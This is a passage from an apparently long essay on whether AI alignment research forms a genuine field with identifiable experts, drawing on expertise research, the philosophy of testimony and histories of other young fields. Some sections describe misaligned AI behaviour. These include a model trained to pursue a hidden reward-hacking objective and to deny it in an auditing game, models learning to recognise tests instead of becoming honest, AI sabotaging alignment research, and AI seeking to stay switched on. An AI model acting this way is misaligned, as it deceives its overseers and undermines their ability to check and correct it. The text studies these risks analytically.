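| Stages of a specialty | Training and recruitment | Regular training for jobs that belong to the subject | Passes | It can train people in methods that don't work |
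| Careers | Whether successors can earn a living | Enough posts for students to plan on | Partly passes; many more trainees than jobs | Donors, companies or customers pay for it anyway |
| Organised movement | Allies, money, places to recruit, persuasive framing | None | Passes | Good organisers can promote a bad idea |
| Reproductive number | Newcomers recruited by each active researcher | Above 1 | Probably passes; roughly 2.7 on guessed durations | Fads recruit quickly too |
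| Lasting growth | Whether papers collapse after a boom | No collapse | Passes so far | Nobody can yet test its main claim |
| Densification exponent | Whether links per author rise as the field grows | Above 1 | Open | Teams get larger without working together |
| Single network | Share of authors in the largest connected piece | Most authors | Open | Young researchers move between groups |
| Agreement at the frontier | Whether reviewers rate new work alike | Better than chance; no science scores high | Open | Reviewers share the same prejudices |
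| Agreement on a core | Whether rival schools accept the same basic results | Nearly everyone accepts them | Open, and doubtful for the field as a whole | People who disagree leave |

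## Whether alignment experts exist and how outsiders could recognise them

A subject can have jobs, journals and a growing network of co-authors but no experts. Alignment researchers are experts only if their work has taught them to judge alignment questions better than able outsiders do, and psychologists know a fair amount about when work improves people's judgement. Even if the field has experts, outsiders still have to identify them without being able to check most of what they say.

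### When practice produces expertise

Psychologists disagreed for years about how competent experts are, partly because they studied different experts. Those who watched physicists and chess masters at work were impressed, while those who compared clinical psychologists' predictions with simple formulas found that the formulas usually did better. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, thought both groups were right about the people they had studied. In his account, competence requires knowledge, certain psychological traits, thinking skills, good decision strategies and a suitable task, and earlier researchers had paid too little attention to the task.

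Shanteau found skill among astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges and insurance analysts. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite long experience. Shanteau put nurses, physicians and auditors in both groups because they were good at some parts of their jobs and bad at others. An auditor may be excellent at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

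Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how expert intuition fails, and Gary Klein had studied firefighters whose intuition works. They compared their evidence in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and found that they mostly agreed about when to trust an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and people need long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn them. Nurses who look after premature babies meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers interviewed them and identified the cues they were using, several of which were not yet in the medical literature.

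As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he understood each one. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he kept feeling that he understood the candidates. Kahneman and Klein concluded that confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is right. It is safer to ask what the person could have learned from.

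People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients on a ward would soon develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands in between, so he was giving them the disease and becoming more confident in his skill each time a prediction came true.

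These conditions apply to intuitive expertise, but people can also become experts through theory. An astronomer can predict an eclipse in a city that hasn't had one for centuries, because astronomers have used the same theory to predict thousands of other events correctly. Engineers landed people on the Moon at the first attempt, after testing the engines, guidance systems and most of the other parts. So researchers can be experts on something that has never happened if they have a well-tested theory or can split the problem into parts that they can get feedback on.

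### Which alignment questions give feedback

"Is this person an alignment expert?" is too broad a question, because alignment researchers work on questions with very different kinds of feedback.

| Question | Are there reliable cues? | How soon do researchers learn whether they were right? |
|---|---|---|
| Will this change in training make the current model refuse more dangerous requests? | Yes | Within days |
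| Has someone planted a hidden goal in this model? | Often | As soon as the person who planted it gives the answer |
| Will this safety method still work on next year's model? | Some | In months, but only a few times in a career |
| Does the model behave well when it thinks nobody is checking? | Few | Quickly, but the answer may be misleading |
| Would a system far more capable than people keep the goals they gave it? | Nobody knows | Perhaps only when it is too late |

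People who train and test current models have good conditions for learning. They can try hundreds of changes a year and see from the results when a guess was bad. They have very likely become better at this than a capable outsider.

The typhoid problem arises when researchers use the same test to improve a model and to judge it. Suppose they find that a model lies in some situations and train it until it stops lying on their test. They may have made it honest, or they may have taught it to recognise that kind of test. The score improves either way, so a researcher who sees this happen fifty times may become very confident without becoming more skilled.

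Nobody has had direct feedback on systems far more capable than people. Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals who lack such feedback often overrate themselves because they are good at something closely related. A financial analyst gets plenty of evidence about which companies are well run, and may then feel able to say which shares are underpriced. An engineer who has fixed many chatbots could make the same mistake about superintelligence. A theorist who has thought about superintelligence for twenty years has had even less correction from experience, so long service is weak evidence of expertise.

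Forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive show what can happen without feedback. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analysed 95 such forecasts made between 1950 and 2012. Excluding predicted dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, so experts disagreed with one another about as much as non-experts did. More than a third of all forecasters put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were writing in. Predicting a date is a different skill from predicting how a system will behave, but in both tasks forecasters rarely learn whether they were right, and Armstrong and his co-authors thought this feature mattered most.

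The best hope for expertise about superintelligence is therefore the kind that astronomers or Moon engineers have. Interpretability researchers might find laws that hold in every network they examine, and theorists can prove theorems about any system that meets certain assumptions. Someone must then judge whether a real superintelligent system would meet those assumptions, and that judgement again belongs in the bottom row of the table.

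### A test with a known answer

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic deliberately created good conditions for feedback in what they called a blind auditing game. They gave a language model a hidden objective and asked other researchers to find it.

The organisers invented 52 flaws in reward models, which companies use in training to predict which answers people will like. One invented flaw was that these models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate makes no sense. The organisers trained the language model on documents that described the flaws, then trained it to exploit most of them. It went on to exploit others that it had only read about, so it had apparently learned the general aim of pleasing reward models by whatever means worked. The organisers also trained it not to admit this.

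Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had access to its internal workings and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They searched the data, questioned the model and examined its internal workings with the sparse-dictionary method from interpretability. The fourth team could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

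The organisers knew the answer, so nobody had to take the auditors' word that they had succeeded. Researchers who played many such games would get the quick, clear feedback that produces skill. But this game doesn't show that alignment researchers are better auditors than other people, because no team of outsiders took part. The teams differed mainly in their access to the model, and access seems to have decided the result. A better test of expertise would compare alignment researchers with good machine-learning engineers who had never worked on alignment, and give both groups the same access.

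The people who planted the objective left documents about it in the training data. A model that picked up a bad goal by accident might have no such documents to find. Skill at finding planted goals could still carry over to accidental ones, but researchers would need to test this on real cases, just as they learned to trust flight simulators by comparing them with real flights.

### Arguments and agreement

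In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two people who both claim expertise but contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side gives, agreement from other experts, assessments of the two people (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Goldman also distinguished two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert knows many of the true answers to a subject's main questions and can work out new ones. In the weaker sense, an expert knows the evidence, the arguments and what the leading people think of them. Many alignment researchers are clearly experts on superintelligence in the weaker sense. They know the literature far better than most computer science professors, but someone could know all of it and still be wrong about superintelligence.

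Novices usually can't check an expert's premises, but Goldman thought they could still learn from watching a debate. If one person answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Speed and polish are much weaker evidence, since people can practise them. Yudkowsky did well on this test against the 2009 AAAI panel, although the panel published almost no arguments for him to answer. The test works only if the strongest critics take part, and busy scientists may not bother to rebut an idea they think is silly. Avoiding defeat is also easier when the debate is about something nobody can observe.

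Agreement looks more promising, because outsiders can count how many people agree. Suppose five people each judge whether a claim is true, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each person who says the claim is true multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If all five say it is true, even odds become (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of almost 99%.

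Now suppose that one person thinks about the claim and the other four repeat what that person says. The odds are still only 2.3 to 1, or 70%. Goldman makes the point with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The weight that a second person, Y, adds to the first, X, is

P(Y agrees given that X agrees and the claim is true) / P(Y agrees given that X agrees and the claim is false).

A blind follower agrees with X with probability 1 whether X is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. A follower who copies X only 40% of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Someone who agrees with X 90% of the time when X is right and 80% when X is wrong multiplies the odds by only 1.125. A small independent group can therefore outweigh a larger group whose members copy each other. Two independent judges of the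 same quality on one side give odds of 5.4 to 1, and five copies of a single judge on the other side reduce them only to 2.3 to 1.

The philosopher David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt the principle is that followers choose whom to follow. If a thousand people carefully compared several teachers and most picked the same one, their choice is some evidence about the teacher, even if they believed everything he said afterwards. How strong that evidence is depends on whether they could tell a good teacher from a merely impressive one.

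Alignment researchers are more independent of one another than a guru's followers, but less so than five judges who decide separately. Many came to the subject through the same essays, forums and fellowships, so agreement among a hundred of them that superintelligence is dangerous is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions. Their agreement counts for more when it comes from people who arrived by another route or started out opposed. Karnofsky, for instance, came to take the risk seriously after his 2012 critique, and wrote about why he had changed his mind. The same applies to sceptics. Professors of computer science share teachers, conferences and ideas about what sounds respectable, so if most of them dismissed the danger because their colleagues did, their agreement is weak evidence too.

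### Credentials and disciplines that vouch for themselves

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, since an institution certifies people who have learned what it considers important. A doctorate in chemistry reassures a stranger because there is other evidence that chemistry works. Alignment has few formal credentials. The nearest equivalents are a selective fellowship, a job at a respected laboratory or an invitation to referee, and most of these show that other alignment researchers think well of someone.

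How much peers' opinions of an expert are worth depends on what they have seen. Klein and his colleagues often identify the best fire commanders by asking other firefighters, who have watched them put out fires and seen how much of each building was left. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, count superior, reproducible performance as part of expertise, but they note that some researchers instead rely on peer nominations based on credentials or reputation. Alignment researchers can watch each other debug a training run, but they have never seen anyone align a superintelligence.

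Credentials in a neighbouring subject can also mislead. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer project on artificial intelligence, in which they thought ten carefully chosen scientists could make a significant advance in two months on one or more problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Nobody was better qualified to judge, but they badly underestimated the difficulty. Ten years later Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, ridiculed the field's optimism and correctly predicted that it would fade. Armstrong and colleagues judged that by any reasonable measure the scientists should have been more reliable than Dreyfus. But they chose this case with hindsight. People remember Dreyfus because he was right, and many other outsiders have confidently said foolish things about AI.

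AI experts may not know the arguments about alignment. In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts on their familiarity with AI safety concepts. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", one of the oldest ideas in the subject. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Even so, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least worried experts also tended to know the fewest concepts.

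This supports Yudkowsky's old suspicion that eminent critics had not examined the arguments, but it doesn't show that examining them would change the critics' minds. People who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger, so worry may lead to familiarity rather than result from it. Some respondents may also have known the idea without its name, since people can understand that a machine can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off without knowing a technical term for this. But the survey does show that the opinion of most AI experts is weak evidence about alignment unless the person citing it knows whether those experts have studied the subject.

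American judges face a similar problem when a witness comes from a discipline that only its own members respect. In 1993 a worn tyre burst on Patrick Carmichael's minivan, and one passenger died. The family sued the manufacturer, and their expert, Dennis Carlson, planned to testify that a defect had caused the burst. He reasoned that the kind of misuse he was looking for leaves at least two of four physical signs, and that if he found fewer, the cause was normally a defect. The tyre had bald patches and two badly repaired punctures, and it showed all four signs to some degree, but Carlson considered them insignificant.

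In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court held that trial judges must check the reliability of all expert testimony, including testimony based on experience. A judge may ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether the relevant community accepts it, though these questions don't all suit every case. The Court added that acceptance by a discipline doesn't help when the discipline itself is unreliable, and gave astrology as an example.

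The justices asked whether Carlson could reliably tell why this particular tyre had failed, not whether inspecting tyres is a good method in general. They agreed with the trial judge, who had not doubted Carlson's qualifications, that he could not. A court that took the same approach to alignment might let a researcher testify about why a chatbot gave a dangerous answer last year, but exclude the same person's estimate of the chance that superintelligence will kill everyone. The court could test the method behind the first opinion and estimate its error rate. It would have little basis for judging the second except some peer review and acceptance within the field.

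This rule only determines what a jury may hear. A court can exclude weak testimony and still reach a verdict, because one side bears the burden of proof. Governments have no such default on superintelligence. If they ignore everyone whose judgement nobody can verify, they still have to decide whether companies may build it. Judging whether an expert's whole field is reliable also remained a problem for courts after *Kumho*, according to the Federal Judicial Center, which trains American judges.

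### Interests

Goldman thought outsiders could often find out who was paying an expert, and he cited a study of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This gap gives readers a reason to discount a favourable conclusion from a company-funded study and to take an unfavourable one seriously. It doesn't prove that anyone distorted their results, since companies may choose to fund studies of drugs that already look good.

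Nearly everyone with relevant knowledge of alignment has a personal stake in what others believe about it. Researchers at AI companies benefit if people think their company's models are safe. Many researchers at non-profits depend on donors who believe AI is extremely dangerous, and might lose their jobs if the danger turned out to be small. Academics who built their careers on other approaches may not want money and attention to move to alignment.

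Outsiders can partly correct for this by giving more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. An AI company's report that its model cheated or deceived its testers is more credible than its assurance that the model is safe. A non-profit researcher's report that a feared behaviour didn't appear also deserves more weight. This method isn't foolproof, because a company can gain a reputation for candour by admitting small faults.

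A bias is harder to see when everyone in a field shares it. Goldman worried that a whole research community might exaggerate the strength of its evidence to funders, since all its members benefit. An outsider who compares two alignment researchers would miss such a bias, because both would share it.

### Yudkowsky's track record

Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence available to a novice. Only specialists can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see who was right. A person who repeatedly gets such questions right must know something that other people don't.

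In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, applied this test to Yudkowsky. Many effective altruists gave extra weight to Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk because he had thought about the subject for so long and had developed many of the main arguments. Garfinkel pointed out that some of Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts had gone badly wrong. In his youth, Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would probably wipe out humanity within about a decade, and he later thought his own small team had a substantial chance of building human-level AI by about 2010. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had been too sure in the 2000s that AI would improve very suddenly, since the arguments for this had gaps that nobody had addressed. He saw a habit of dramatic, overconfident prediction and concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers.

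The main weakness of Garfinkel's case is that he cherry-picked his examples, as he openly said. Someone who has published opinions for 25 years will have been wrong many times, and a critic who looks only for mistakes will find them. Yudkowsky's defenders compared the nanotechnology forecast to a bad school essay. Garfinkel replied that most teenagers don't found an organisation based on their essays, and that the forecast closely resembled what Yudkowsky was now saying about AI. But he later conceded that he should have either properly defended his conclusion about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or left it out.

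Another alignment researcher objected to the whole method. He argued that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided big claims, and that a mixed record comes with breaking new ground. He thought the effective altruism movement's shift towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade was better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list. Garfinkel answered that being original and being well calibrated are different things. The first physicist to take a strange theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, and may be too fond of it. Originality is a good reason to read someone's work but a much weaker reason to adopt their probability estimate, and by 2022 people wanted to know whether the chance of catastrophe was nearer 5% or 99%.

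Some of the movement's shift may reflect people copying others' views. Garfinkel noted that a very pessimistic essay Yudkowsky published in 2022 had a large effect on readers although it contained no significant new arguments. If some of them changed their minds because of who wrote it, their agreement isn't independent evidence that he was right.

A fair record of Yudkowsky's forecasts would include those that turned out well. By early 2022, Christiano had put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky had put it at 16% or more. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. This favours Yudkowsky, but only by about two to one, because his probability was roughly twice Christiano's. It would take six or seven such results in a row to reach odds of 100 to 1. Forecasts about how quickly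 AI improves are also only indirect evidence about whether a superintelligent system would keep its goals.

Nobody has collected all the dated forecasts of leading alignment researchers and their critics and scored them by a rule fixed in advance. Until someone does, people will keep choosing examples that suit them. Even with a complete list, novices might not be able to tell who the experts are. One philosopher argues that they can't apply criteria like Goldman's well enough to escape doubt, because doing so itself takes expertise. That seems too pessimistic about forecasts of medals, which anyone can check, but right about deciding which forecasts are relevant to superintelligence.

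### Whether anyone checks the results

Outsiders need less trust in an expert whose results others have independently confirmed. Peer review, which the Alignment Journal pays for, is a weaker check because referees normally read a paper without repeating the work.

Keivan Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct for alignment research that includes independent verification. To see how common such verification is, Navaie examined ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. Four were about training on human feedback, three about red-teaming and safety evaluation, two about interpretability and one about robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Nine discussed their limitations properly, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and only one met his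 standard for transparency.

Zero out of ten sounds decisive, but ten is a small number. Navaie gives a 95% confidence interval that runs from 0% to 27.8%. He used Wilson's method, which keeps every true rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/10). The observed rate is zero, so the highest value it keeps is the one where

*p*² = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/10.

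Dividing by *p* gives *p* = 0.384 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.384/1.384, or 27.8%. If that were the true rate, each paper would have a 72.2% chance of lacking a check, and ten papers in a row would lack one about 4% of the time (0.722¹⁰), which is unlikely but possible. So the pilot is compatible with any verification rate from zero to about one paper in four.

Navaie also coded all ten papers himself. A second person might have read some of them differently, and he has a stake in the result because he wants people to adopt his code. He acknowledges the problem and plans a study of at least 30 papers with a second coder.

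His measure has another weakness, which a larger sample of papers wouldn't fix. A paper that announces a new result can't cite a replication of it unless someone repeated the work before publication, so most good chemistry papers would also fail this test when published. It would be more informative to count later attempts to reproduce alignment papers from three years ago and compare the numbers with those for the rest of machine learning. Navaie is probably right that independent checks are rare in alignment, but we can't tell from his pilot whether they are rarer than in neighbouring fields.

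### When AI models do the research

By 2026, the candidates for alignment expert included AI models. That August, Anthropic reported that AI agents had found ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, without making the models less capable. The agents' best method against deception did better than ideas from experienced researchers, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The agents succeeded on the kind of problem that gives quick feedback, because each safety benchmark produces a score.

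The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in April 2025 that whether people can safely hand alignment research to AI depends a great deal on whether they can evaluate it. He divides research into three kinds. The first only has to improve a number, such as training speed. In the second, which he calls normal science, people check results with experiments or proofs. The third is conceptual research, which includes much of philosophy and some of alignment. Experiments and proofs don't help much there, and people can only think about whether an argument is right. Humanity has a poor record of reaching agreement that way. Alignment is also a young field with few experts to judge whether work is good, so AI developers have fewer examples to train on.

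Carlsmith is fairly optimistic all the same. He expects AI to be able to do a huge amount of experimental alignment research that people can check. Some of that research could produce better ways to check AI's work, such as methods for supervising AI or detecting one that is deliberately sabotaging its work. People could then use these methods on the conceptual questions. They can also evaluate the AI itself by studying how it behaves on problems where they know the answer and whether it behaves the same way on problems where they don't.

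One critic replied that conceptual judgement is already essential in normal science. He had found two measurements of how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal, one about a millisecond and the other about ten. Repeating both experiments would only have reproduced both numbers. He thought one group had instead measured how quickly the chemical left the gap between the cells. A person could easily check an AI's claim to have found such a mistake, but if the AI reviewed a paper and reported none, they would have no simple way to confirm that it hadn't missed one. Carlsmith answered that experiments could still help settle a case like this once somebody had raised the possibility. That is true, but a reviewer who has seen only the AI's clean report may not think to raise it.

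Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which concerns the final judgement that an AI system is safe to deploy. Researchers can't test a very advanced AI by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to test something else, such as its honesty on a set of questions, and then decide how relevant the result is to the real danger. They have no clear standard for deciding this, and people make systematic mistakes about it. Bowkis and colleagues therefore think that AI systems doing alignment research could produce a convincing safety assessment that is catastrophically wrong, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone.

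Adding more judges doesn't protect against this, just as a guru's followers add no evidence for what he says. If a hundred copies of one model approve an assessment, that is little more evidence than one copy's approval, because they were trained on the same data and are likely to share the same blind spots. Models from different companies are somewhat more independent, but they were also trained on much of the same internet text.

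Human specialists who assess research they couldn't have done themselves are in the position of Goldman's novice. They can still follow an argument, look for conflicts of interest and track which models turned out to be right. Unlike a true novice, they also know which questions to ask. Researchers could measure whether that is enough by planting mistakes in AI-written alignment papers, as Anthropic planted an objective in a model. Some would be ordinary statistical errors, and others would be bad inferences from a test score to a claim about safety. Alignment specialists and good machine-learning researchers from outside the field would then try to find them. If the specialists caught no more of the bad inferences than the outsiders did, it would be hard to see what their expertise added to deciding whether a system is safe.

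## How other young fields succeeded or stalled

Historians can say how some other young fields turned out, which nobody can yet do for alignment research. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, looked at several of these fields for Open Philanthropy, where he worked after leaving MIRI. He chose cases partly because they resembled AI risk research as he saw it in mid-2016 and partly because good histories existed. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and described his accounts of the other fields as rougher impressions.

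His main finding was that people had already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often worked. This is encouraging for a funder. But a field can grow without its researchers learning much, and bioethics is a good case for distinguishing growth from learning.

### How bioethicists became the experts

Until the 1960s, most Americans assumed that doctors were the authorities on medical ethics. The American Medical Association published principles, but from 1903 until the 1970s, according to the historian Robert Baker, it left each doctor to interpret them. Heart transplants and other new treatments raised questions the principles didn't answer, such as when a surgeon may treat a donor as dead. Scandals also put pressure on doctors' authority. In the Tuskegee study, which became public in 1972, government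 researchers had followed hundreds of Black men with syphilis for decades without treating them.

In 1968 Senator Walter Mondale held hearings on a proposed national commission to study such questions. Several surgeons were openly hostile, as extracts Open Philanthropy published with the report show. Christiaan Barnard, who had recently performed the first human heart transplant, told the senators they were "seeing ghosts where there are no ghosts". His former teacher Owen Wangensteen couldn't see how theologians, lawyers or philosophers would help, because "the fellow who holds the apple can peel it best". Hanson took a milder version of this view in 2009, saying that leading AI researchers surely knew something about the future of AI that Yudkowsky didn't.

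Theologians and philosophers took up the questions anyway, and foundations paid for places where they could work on them full-time. The founders of the Hastings Center, which opened in 1969 with Rockefeller money, expected to employ at most four or five people, but they had 15 by the end of the 1970s. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened at Georgetown University in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Muehlhauser estimated that foundations and other early funders gave a total of $10 to $20 million up to the end of the 1970s. The estimate is rough because Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, who wrote a history of the field, knew of no research that compared its sources of funding over time.

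Commissions and courts then needed advisers, and bioethicists had already studied the issues. Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher at the Kennedy Institute, wrote the Belmont Report for a national commission on research with human subjects while he and James Childress were writing a textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Doctors had written no rival textbook because medical schools had not required the subject, so there was no market for one. When the schools began teaching it, many students learned to discuss ethics in Beauchamp and Childress's terms: autonomy, beneficence, justice, and non-maleficence (avoiding harm).

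Baker's best evidence that the doctors' neglect mattered comes from Europe, where hospitals had the same new treatments. The Dutch medical association kept its authority over medical ethics and negotiated euthanasia rules with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision. In the United States, where organised medicine had stepped back, officials turned to outsiders.

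### What the medical schools taught

The most striking evidence that bioethicists succeeded comes from medical schools. None of the 94 American schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics. Muehlhauser quotes Baker as saying that 84% of schools required one by 1984.

The rise was real, but these two figures measure different things. *Bioethics Education*, an encyclopedia article, and *Time for a unified approach to medical ethics* (Lakhan, Hamlat and colleagues, 2009) almost certainly both describe the survey behind the 84%. That survey counted schools that taught "human values" in some form during the first two years. Surveys that asked about required courses, including a 1982 survey described in *Teaching Ethics in the Health Care Setting Part I*, found far fewer schools.

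| Year | What the schools reported | How many |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | A required course in medical ethics | 0 of 94 |
| 1974 | Some required teaching of medical ethics | 6 of 107 |
| 1982 | Medical ethics as a required course | 38 of 127 (30%) |
| 1985 | Some teaching of "human values" in the first two years | 84% |
| 1989 | A separate required course | 43 of 127 (34%) |
| 2000 | A separate required course | 46 of 125 (37%) |
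| 2000 | Ethics as part of another required course | 104 of 125 (83%) |

In 1972 no American medical school had a required ethics course. In the 1980s about a third did, and most of the others covered the subject elsewhere. Some of the later teaching came about because the body that accredits these schools began to require it in 1985.

### Knowledge or authority

A school that requires a course accepts someone's authority to teach it, but that doesn't show that the teacher's judgement is good. Lakhan and colleagues found no agreement on what medical ethics courses should contain. One survey in 2000 counted 39 topics across American schools, and the average school covered 13 of them. Some studies found that ethics teaching improved students' moral reasoning, while others found that it made doctors less sensitive to ethical problems.

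Edmund Pellegrino, a physician and leading bioethicist, admitted in 1989 that there was generally no good evidence that ethics teaching changed how doctors behave. According to *Does teaching medical ethics ensure good knowledge, attitude, and reported practice?*, he added that nobody had shown that teaching biochemistry makes better doctors either. This is a fair defence of teaching ethics, but it supports ethicists' claim to expertise less well, because biochemists can show in a laboratory that they know how an enzyme works.

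Bioethicists know the legal cases and the standard arguments better than most doctors do, which makes them experts in Goldman's weaker sense. They can test some of their claims, such as whether patients understand a consent form, but they have no similar test of whether a doctor may help a dying patient to die. The European comparison suggests that their recognition as experts had little to do with better judgement. Dutch and American officials faced similar questions but turned to different experts, apparently because the Dutch medical association had kept its authority and the American one had let it go.

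Even in the United States, recognition of bioethicists is limited. *Policymakers' engagement with ethicists to improve public health in the United States* describes a survey that included a paragraph explaining what bioethicists do, in case some policymakers had never heard of them.

Like bioethicists, alignment researchers filled a gap. Most computer scientists had not worked on alignment, so when the British government wanted people to judge alignment proposals, it had to rely heavily on those who had. That would have given them authority whether or not they were right. But their mistakes are easier to detect than those of bioethicists. If a bioethicist gives bad advice about a dying patient, people may never agree that it was bad, whereas a system that an alignment researcher has called safe may do something obviously unsafe. Alignment researchers who keep judging safety correctly could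 earn a kind of recognition that most bioethicists can't.

### Two fields that stalled

Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology both had devoted supporters and some philanthropic money, but neither attracted many scientists. Cryonicists preserve people at very low temperatures after medicine has failed to save them, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. In about fifty years, cryonics companies had preserved only about 250 people. In the 1980s, Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology, which would use tiny machines called assemblers to build almost anything atom by atom.

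Muehlhauser thought the advocates of cryonics and nanotechnology had made similar mistakes. They wrote for the public before they had done much technical work, and they got a lot of press. This annoyed scientists in the nearest established fields, cryobiology (the study of what cold does to living tissue) and chemistry, partly because some of them wrongly assumed the publicity had brought in a lot of money. The advocates also spoke dismissively of these scientists, who were their most obvious recruits.

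Cryobiologists responded by shutting cryonicists out. According to the cryonicist Mike Darwin, cryobiologists kept calling cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. He says the cryobiologists also changed their society's bylaws to keep cryonicists from joining, and wrote to California's funeral regulator to ask for an investigation. They threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, he says, so the cryonicists had to build their own. Darwin was on one side of the dispute, so his account may be one-sided.

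Drexler's exclusion was more public. On 1 December 2003, *Chemical and Engineering News* published an exchange of letters in which the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley told him that assemblers were impossible. Two days later, President George W. Bush signed a law that provided $3.7 billion for nanotechnology. Most of the money went to projects closer to ordinary chemistry and materials science, and none was set aside for Drexler's proposal.

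Muehlhauser was very unsure whether the advocates' behaviour made much difference. Perhaps scientists stayed away simply because they doubted that anyone could revive a frozen brain or build an assembler. If so, behaving more politely would have made the advocates' critics more polite but would not have brought in many more recruits.

Early Friendly AI shared several of these faults. Yudkowsky wrote a long technical design in 2001, but he made his case mainly in blog posts, and the Singularity Institute ran a popular conference for years before deciding to do only research. He was also dismissive of the academics and philosophers he most needed to persuade.

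Friendly AI is less like cryonics in how neighbouring scientists reacted. AI researchers mostly ignored it. The AAAI panel was sceptical, but AI researchers seem to have mounted nothing like the cryobiologists' campaign against cryonics, and by 2014 the AI researcher Stuart Russell was working on the problem. MIRI also gave up its popular conference and the word "Friendly".

The largest difference was that AI improved quickly enough for researchers to study early versions of the systems Yudkowsky had worried about, which had little to do with anyone's manners. Cryobiologists still have no revived patient to examine, and chemists have no molecular assembler. If AI had stayed as it was in 2009, Friendly AI might well, under any name, have ended up like cryonics.

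The narrower programme of encoding human values in a machine is more like Drexler's. He made the word "nanotechnology" famous, but it came to mean other people's work. Similarly, "AI safety" now mostly refers to work on language models. But chemists dropped Drexler's goal along with his methods, while many alignment researchers still share Yudkowsky's goal.

### What money can buy

American geriatrics, the medical care of old people, shows how a foundation can build up a field. In the early 1980s the specialty already had journals, textbooks and professional societies, but it was small for a country whose population was about to age. The John A. Hartford Foundation gave up most of its other work to expand the specialty. By 2012 the foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million, about $15 million a year.

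The foundation paid for research centres, doctoral students, new courses and the retraining of established doctors, nurses and social workers. It also worked with its grantees to get questions about old people into medical licensing exams, which gave every school a reason to teach the subject. Muehlhauser thought some of the grants were disappointing but the strategy basically worked, and he had little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without it.

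Patients' health could show whether geriatricians knew anything, so nobody had to treat the foundation's funding as proof. In randomised trials, old people in hospital who had a full geriatric assessment were somewhat more likely to be alive and living at home months later. Despite the foundation's spending, the United States had fewer certified geriatricians in the early 2020s than in 2000, mainly because other specialties paid better.

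Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal rules, grew faster because newcomers could use its method at once. The legal scholar Henry Manne ran short courses in economics for law professors and judges, and by 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one. Muehlhauser relied here on a history by the political scientist Steven Teles, who interviewed some of the early scholars. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled getting tenure for pointing out that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow, which writers on bankruptcy law had overlooked. The subject also appealed to conservative foundations, which spent at least $4.45 million on it between 1985 and 1989.

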